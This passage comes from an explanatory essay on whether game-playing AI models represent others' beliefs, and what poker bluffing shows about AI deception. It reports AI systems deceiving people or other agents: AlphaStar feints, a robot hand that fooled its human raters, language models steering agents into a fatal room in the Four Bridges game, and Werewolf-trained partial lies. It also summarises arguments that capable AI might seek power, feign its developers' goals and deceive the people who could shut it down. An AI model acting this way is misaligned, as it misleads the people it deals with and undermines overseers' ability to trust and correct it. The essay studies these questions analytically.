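The developers could also test a second withheld hand, in which she glimpses a queen but misses its exchange for the jack. She must then have the king, so she will call a bet, and the program should check. This would catch a program that bluffs after every secret exchange.

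A program could pass both tests by keeping track of the last card she saw. In this game, that record works as well as a belief model, but it would fail if the dealer told her about the exchange instead of letting her see it. Each new condition of this kind rules out some simple rules, but never all of them. Ward and colleagues' test for intention is also behavioural, so it shows what an action depends on but not how the program stores the information.

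A failure is also hard to interpret, because a player may have the information without acting on it. The language models that Sobotka and colleagues studied did not fully use the information in their own activations or the beliefs they reported. In about 95% of the repeated games, they would have earned more by playing the best response to the opponent's strategy as read from those activations.

### Reading beliefs from activations

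Researchers look for information in a network's activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular quantity from them. They run the network on many examples with known answers, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. An early paper, *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), used this method on agents that had to spread out over several locations. A simple probe could read the other agents' destinations from each agent's activations. However, a destination is a goal, and an agent could predict it without representing the other agents' beliefs.

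Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to poker in *Emergent World Beliefs*. They trained a network with 87 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, on over two million computer-generated hands of six-player no-limit hold'em. The network learned to fill in missing parts of each hand's written record, without labels showing which hands were strong.

The researchers then probed for hand rank, such as a pair or two pairs. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, was right about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear probe with one extra layer about 98%. They also probed for equity, a player's chance of winning, using records that hid everyone else's cards. The correlation between the probe's estimates and the simulated equity was 0.59, so the estimates accounted for about a third of the variation.

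Both quantities describe the strength of a player's own hand, not what an opponent holds or what an opponent thinks this player holds. Representing opponents' beliefs would also have helped the network little in training. The simulated players acted on their own equity and on randomly chosen settings, such as how often to bluff, and never adapted to one another, so one could predict their actions without knowing what any of them thought about the others' cards.

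Even the 98% result for hand rank is less impressive than it looks, because hand rank can be computed directly from cards in the record. The nonlinear probe may have computed some of the ranks itself from traces of those cards. Both quantities were easiest to read in the early layers, closest to the input. Kamel and colleagues attribute this to later layers keeping only what helps with prediction, but it would also happen if the probe was mostly reading the input. Their theoretical appendix proposes probing for ranges and editing them, which would test for beliefs more directly, but they don't report any such tests.

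To control for this problem, Sobotka and colleagues trained a predictor as simple as their probes on the raw information in the prompt. It did about as well as the probes at estimating an opponent's mix of actions, which is close to a simple count of past moves. But it did little better than guessing on quantities that require more computation, such as which of two types of opponent the model faced. The probes did better on those quantities, so the language model must have computed part of the answer.

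Their probes could also estimate an opponent's hidden card in the 20-card version of Kuhn poker, more accurately than the models did when asked directly. Such an estimate is a belief about hidden facts, the second grade on the scale. The estimates became less reliable as a hand went on. By the third turn, the correlation between changes in the estimate and the changes implied by Bayes' rule had fallen below half its initial value.

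Other researchers have looked for representations of someone else's beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave the language model Mistral-7B short stories like the Sally-Anne test. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others. The researchers then added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and probed the model for whether the statement was true from Noor's point of view and from that of someone who knew everything.

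Researchers probed each of the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes of many heads could identify what was actually true. Probes of most heads did no better than chance at identifying Noor's point of view, but those of a group of heads in the middle layers identified it correctly more than 80% of the time.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how a language model answers questions about characters' beliefs. In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object, and each may be unaware of what the other has done. The model first retrieves an identifier for the state that answers the question, then uses it to retrieve the word for that state. If the story says that one character can see the other, the model also retrieves information about the observed character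 and uses it to update the observer's beliefs.

This comes closer to the fourth grade than the poker results do, because a character's belief can differ from the truth and depends on what that character saw. However, the model is reading rather than playing, and the characters' beliefs are about milk and other objects. A bluffer needs to know what somebody believes about the bluffer's own cards.

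A poker probe for an opponent's beliefs about a player would need carefully matched hands. Those beliefs usually depend on how the player has bet, and the player's bets depend on its cards, so a probe that seemed to detect the beliefs could really be detecting the player's own cards or past bets. The last two rows of the Kuhn table avoid this problem because each player holds the same card in both rows and only the opponent's belief differs.

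### Changing the belief

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess, says that a representation can correlate with a property "the model never actually uses", and that only an intervention can reveal this.

The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to predict legal moves with over 99% accuracy, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). It could have done this by learning which moves tend to follow which, or by keeping track of the board.

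Li, Hopkins and their co-authors trained probes to read the contents of each square. They then changed the network's activations to match a different board, for example one with a piece's colour switched. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even though the list of moves in its input stayed the same. This is strong evidence that it used an internal board to choose its moves.

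At first, researchers could read the board well only with nonlinear probes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes also worked when each piece was labelled as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. So a probe can fail because researchers have described a quantity differently from the way the network stores it. For instance, a poker network might store whether an opponent thinks her hand is ahead, rather than the probability she gives to the jack.

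The same kind of edit could test a network trained on the Kuhn poker game with glimpses. Suppose a probe can read which card the professional thinks the network has. The network checks in a hand where she has seen its jack. If researchers change the activations so that the probe reads "king", the network should bet instead.

An edit that made the network more aggressive would have the same effect, so the researchers should also try the reverse edit, from "king" to "jack". This should make the network bet its jack less, because she will call. It should also make the network bet its king more, because betting the king earns two chips if she calls with the queen and only one if she folds. A change in general aggression would move both rates in the same direction.

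A variable that represents "she will fold" rather than her belief would also pass this check. To rule this out, the developers could include some training opponents who call every bet whatever they believe. Against these opponents, changing the card that the network represents her as having in mind should not affect whether it bluffs, while setting a prediction to "she will fold" should still make it bluff.

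Existing interventions come close to parts of this test. Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations of Mistral-7B's attention heads in the direction that their probe associated with the main character believing something false. The model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while shifts in random directions had no effect. Its accuracy on questions about true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%.

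An edit that only pushes the model towards one kind of answer could raise one score and lower the other, so a better measure is how often the model answers both versions of the same story correctly. For Mistral-7B, this rose from 31% to 58%. For DeepSeek-7B, it barely changed, from 37% to 38%, even though accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%. The edit seems to have improved how well Mistral-7B tracks beliefs, but it may only have changed which answer DeepSeek-7B tended to give.

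Sobotka and colleagues used their probes to edit language models, trying to make them play a hidden-information poker game as if the opponent had a higher card. They compared the result with how the models played when the opponent really had one. The edit moved gpt-oss, a small open model from OpenAI, closer to that play in only about half of the trials, as often as a random change would. In the simpler repeated games, edits to the opponent's supposed strategy worked about 70% of the time.

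They also found that models can choose well even when a belief about the opponent is hard to read from their activations. In one experiment, a model had to infer an opponent's type from past moves, which took one, two or three steps. The type was hardest to read from the activations when the inference took three steps, yet the larger models chose the best response most often in that condition. These models may have responded directly to the past moves and the payoffs.

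Edits have worked much better in small networks that researchers trained for the purpose. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict two simulated agents that responded to each other's outputs. Each agent had a hidden state, and the network represented its estimates of the two states in separate parts of its activations. Replacing one estimate with an estimate from a different sequence moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule would give for the new combination, although the edit worked less well for some of the other pairs of agents they tried.

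Storing the estimates separately saves space. In another of their experiments, describing all the combined possibilities for three agents would have taken up to 728 numbers, but separate estimates needed at most 24. A game-playing network could store a separate estimate for each opponent for the same reason. But separate estimates are not always enough if the network sees only part of the interaction, as a poker player does. When the researchers hid one agent's outputs, an exact calculation needed about 22 dimensions instead of eight, and the network's activations became more complicated.

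The simulated agents were simple machines with hidden states and no beliefs about each other, so this result also belongs to the second grade. It shows that researchers can find and change a single estimate cleanly when they already know what the network should be estimating. They might not know this for a network that learned poker by self-play.

A failed edit is weak evidence that a belief is absent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists several ways such experiments go wrong. An edit may change several correlated quantities at once or put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. Several parts of the network may also produce the same behaviour, so changing one has little effect. Any of these could help explain the poor result with gpt-oss.

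### Do deception probes in Among Us detect a modelled belief?

Probes can also seem to detect deception in games. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play the game of that name with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave the models the rules but no examples of how to deceive. They trained linear probes on contrasting honest and dishonest examples from outside the game, then tested whether the probes could pick out deceptive actions from the activations of Phi-4, a Microsoft model.

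Their measure is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen deceptive action than to a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.984 for spoken statements and 0.653 for all actions, most of which were not speech. The figure for all actions rose to 0.948 when the input also included the model's written thinking.

These scores provide little evidence about whether an impostor models what the crewmates believe. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the labels for deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso say these labels were "very correlated" with being an impostor, and crewmates almost never lied. A probe that detected only the impostor's role would therefore have scored nearly as well as one that detected deception. The researchers acknowledge that their methods might work for such uninteresting reasons.

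The result for spoken statements raises a further doubt, because the network's input in that condition seems to have contained only the statement. If so, the network had no information about what the other players had seen or whom they suspected, and the probe must have responded to something in the wording.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried an intervention, using a method that breaks a network's activations into many separate features. One feature, related to promoting honesty, identified impostors with a score of 0.967. But when the researchers used the best features to steer Llama 3.3, small changes left the impostors acting as before, and large ones made them hallucinate. There is no sign that the features, though good for detection, controlled the lying.

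Better lie detectors would not necessarily answer the question either. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a much broader set of examples to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They explicitly did not try to detect an intention to deceive. Belief manipulation depends on what the listener believes, which such a probe does not measure. The probe would also miss many of the vague statements that made up most of the deception in Milkowski and Weninger's games.

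To test whether a player represents others' beliefs, researchers would need a quantity that varies among players with the same role. One possibility is how strongly the others suspect the speaker, which researchers could measure by privately asking each player, before every statement, whom they would vote to eject. Crewmates come under suspicion too, so a probe that detected only roles would predict this badly. If a probe predicted suspicion accurately, researchers could lower the estimate inside an impostor's network and see whether the impostor stopped defending itself.

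## What does bluffing in games show about deception outside them?

A bluff can give someone a false belief whether or not the program represents that belief. Peter Park and four co-authors treat this as a warning in their 2023 survey *AI Deception*, which counts Pluribus's bluffs among more than a dozen cases of learned deception. Another case is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, which outperformed 99.8% of active human players. Players see only part of the map, and according to the survey, AlphaStar learned to feint by sending forces to an area it was not going to attack, as a distraction. However, an attack that AlphaStar began and then abandoned would look much the same. To identify a feint, one would need evidence that the movement helped AlphaStar because the opponent reacted to it.

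### Are bluffs and feints deception?

Park and his co-authors define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. Their best argument for taking games seriously is that nobody programmed the deceptive tactics. The systems learned them while being trained to win, and training for other goals can produce similar tactics.

AI systems can also learn to mislead people outside games. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and rewarded it when people watching through a camera approved of the result. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The system wasn't explicitly aware of the people judging it, so even systems with no model of anyone's beliefs can learn to mislead people.

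Noam Brown, one of Pluribus's developers, told Popular Science that the program is "focused on playing a strategy that's unpredictable". The magazine's reporter added in the article, *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, that the program sees bluffing as a strategy and not as a lie.

Kuhn poker supports Brown's description, because a program could publish its equilibrium strategy, including how often it bluffs, and lose nothing by doing so. Few everyday deceptions would still work if they were disclosed this way. If a trusted car dealer announced that he hides faults in a third of his cars, buyers would offer less for all of them.

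The professionals who played Pluribus did not know its strategy, so they had to estimate from its play how often it bluffed. If they underestimated that frequency, its bets misled them on average as well as on particular hands. Brown said that they found no effective way to adapt, but this doesn't show how often they believed it was bluffing.

Another defence of bluffing is that the rules allow it. Everyone who plays poker accepts that a bet doesn't guarantee anything about the player's cards, so on this view a bluff deceives nobody. The traditional definition of lying, which Park and his co-authors cite, supports part of this argument. It requires the speaker to say something they believe is false and to intend the listener to believe it. A player who bets makes no statement about their cards, so the bet isn't a lie.

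Saying "I have the king" while holding the jack would be a lie by that definition. The philosopher Thomas Carson adds that a liar must warrant, or vouch for, the truth of the statement. If poker players don't expect one another to vouch for what they say at the table, the false claim about the king is not a lie by his definition.

People can deceive without lying, and they can agree to be fooled. Someone who buys a ticket to a magic show may still form a false belief about where the coin went. Similarly, a poker professional who folds the better hand to a program's bluff has a false belief about who is ahead. The program hasn't wronged her, because she agreed to play, but it has still deceived her.

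Consent also depends on knowing what kind of game one is playing. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a game where most players lacked this knowledge. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food. An agent alone in one of these scores two points, two agents together score one each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that chooses the fourth room, the "death room", loses a point. The researchers told one agent which room this was, and the others did not know that anyone had been told. Nobody told the informed agent to deceive, and it could still get the highest score after warning the others.

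Across eight models, the informed agent deceived in 73% of 392 runs, under a broad definition of deception that includes staying silent. The rate ranged from 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. In 69% of its runs, Grok 4.6 either stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another agent in the death room. Claude Opus 5 was more active, proposing the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs.

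When the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, deception collapsed in six of the eight models. A poker bluff works even though everyone knows the cards are hidden, but for most of these models, deception seems to have depended on the other agents not knowing that anyone had a secret. It therefore can't be defended on the grounds that they had accepted the risk of being deceived. The announcement may also have prompted the informed agent to share what it knew.

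Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model. This could mean that the others were indifferent to the harm or treated the warning as part of the game.

### Rewarded deception and deception as a by-product

A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), distinguishes two origins of deception. One is programmed deception, in which developers reward the agent partly for what an observer infers about its goals, as with Aitchison and colleagues' bonus for misleading observers. An agent can earn such a reward by choosing actions that fit several possible goals, or by acting as if it had a false one, which often means giving up some of its real reward in the short term.

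Emergent deception arises without any explicit reward for deceiving. The survey describes three sources, in order of increasing sophistication and risk. A model may imitate deception in its training data. It may learn to deceive because deceiving raises a reward that doesn't match what the developers wanted. Or it may acquire an unintended goal during training and pretend to share the developers' goal until it can pursue its own.

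Pluribus and AlphaStar received no reward for changing anyone's beliefs, but their bluffing isn't clearly an unwanted by-product either. Their developers wanted them to win, and good poker requires bluffing. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball is a clearer case of an unwanted by-product, because its developers wanted it to actually grasp the ball. Bluffing therefore shows that an ordinary reward can produce misleading signals, but it isn't an example of a system departing from its developers' intentions.

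The survey also suggests three signs that deception is strategic rather than an error: the signal becomes more likely as its payoff rises, it recurs in similar situations, and it affects what the receiver believes and does. Poker bluffs show all three, even when they come from a stored table. These signs help identify a deceptive strategy, but they don't show whether the system models the receiver.

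### Strategic awareness

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns a much more demanding set of abilities than those needed to bluff in a game. He considers highly capable systems that plan using models of the world and have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that their models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

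Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use these predictions in its plans. Carlsmith hypothesizes that such systems would have reasons to seek power by default, because power helps with a wide range of objectives. Deceiving the people who could turn them off would be one way to keep that power.

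Carlsmith says that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its models cover only the Go board. The same reasoning applies to Pluribus, whose search covers only cards, bets and ranges. It has no variable for the computer it runs on or for the possibility that someone will end the match, and none of its actions could affect either. Improving its poker strategy would not add this information. Cepheus, unlike AlphaGo and Pluribus, doesn't plan during a game.

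The scale of belief representation describes whose beliefs a system tracks, while strategic awareness depends on how much of the world the system models, so strategic awareness doesn't correspond to a single grade. At a minimum, a strategically aware system needs something like the second grade, beliefs about facts, but those beliefs must cover computers, institutions and people, not just hidden cards.

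A system would need more to plan to deceive its overseers. The third grade would help little, because it represents an observer who knows the system's strategy, and overseers who knew that the system planned to resist being turned off would not be fooled. The system would need the fourth grade, a model of what these particular overseers have seen and what they mistakenly believe. But the fourth grade isn't enough for strategic awareness. The buyer in Alon and colleagues' fruit game predicts the seller's false belief, yet its model covers only two fruits, their distances and their prices.

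Carlsmith counts a system as planning with a model of the world if it behaves enough like a system that plans this way to justify the same predictions, whatever its internal representations. In principle, a policy shaped only by reward could meet this standard, but it would have to respond sensibly to a huge variety of situations that its training did not include.

He also warns against assuming that an AI system needs the same abilities as people to perform the same task. For example, it is unclear whether AlphaStar does any high-level planning, though one might have expected StarCraft to require it. Superhuman bluffing is likewise poor evidence of strategic awareness. A system that lacks strategic awareness also isn't necessarily honest, as the robot hand shows.

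Unlike poker programs, language models learn about people, computers and institutions from their training text. The same model might also play Werewolf in training and later answer customers' questions, so habits it learned in the game could affect its other work.

### Do habits learned in games carry over?

Programs built for one game have little opportunity to deceive anyone outside it. Starace and colleagues assign their lowest risk category to the agents built by Aitchison and colleagues. The agents' method of deception works only with a stable set of players who have identifiable roles, and observers who reason about the probabilities of those roles. Each round starts afresh, so no deception carries over to the next. The same category includes Solly, a program that learned a reduced form of Liar's Poker through self-play and reached an elite human level.

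Evidence about language models is thin, but one experiment tested the question directly. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games. The model first learned to imitate turns from winning players. It then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded winning and penalised losing or giving an unreadable answer. It practised both as a hidden player and as a player trying to find them.

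The researchers then gave the model 290 conversations from AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has an incentive to conceal unwelcome information, such as a known problem with a product's zipper. Another language model judged the answers.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
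| After 180 reinforcement updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 reinforcement updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning replaced some outright lies with partial lies, in which the model concealed something or equivocated. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly after the imitation stage.

A similar shift occurred in the games. Between the end of imitation and the last update, the share of hidden players' speeches that contained a known falsehood fell from 13% to 7%, while the share that accused someone the player knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. Such accusations are harder to disprove than false statements about what happened.

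These results suggest that a way of deceiving can carry over from games to ordinary conversation, but not that the games made the model less truthful overall. The honesty results come from a single training run. No comparison model received the same amount of reinforcement learning on tasks that did not reward deception, so the change might have other causes. After reinforcement learning, the model took no action on about 4% of its turns in these conversations, up from 0.1%, and the judge may have counted some of this silence as concealment.

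Even within the games, the model's success at deception did not carry over to a new opponent. When it played the hidden side, its win rate against Gemma-3-27B, the opponent it had trained against, rose from 51.9% after imitation to 74.4% after 180 updates. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never faced, its win rate was 37.5% both before and after those updates. When it had to find the hidden players instead, its win rate against the new opponent rose from 40.8% to 57.2%.

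The deceptive tactics therefore seem to have suited Gemma's habits specifically, as one would expect of what Alon and colleagues call model-free deception. The training also did not significantly improve performance in a separate set of bluffing games.

Other experiments have measured reasoning instead of honesty. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by self-play on Kuhn poker alone. Its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 43.4. Adding tic-tac-toe and a simple negotiation game to the training raised the score to 44.5. A Llama model and a DeepSeek model that had already received more training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points, respectively.

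The poker-trained model also won 81.6% of its games of Truth and Deception against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 49.6% before training. But a version trained only on tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden information, won 79.9%, so most of the improvement doesn't seem to depend on learning to bluff.

The gains in reasoning may not depend on games either. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model to imitate a larger model. Training on examples from the three games in *SPIRAL* raised its average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 60.6, while the same amount of reasoning data without games raised it to 60.8. Examples from 29 families of games raised it somewhat more, to 62.5, and self-play after that brought it to 64.9.

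Training a model on bad examples outside games can make it less honest beyond those examples. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that a model could become dishonest when as little as 1% of the examples in an otherwise standard training set were misaligned. Training a model to lie in Werewolf might affect its honesty elsewhere less, because the rules give it a reason to lie that applies only during the game. The experiment by He and colleagues can't settle this, because it rewarded the model for deceiving in some games and for exposing deception in others.
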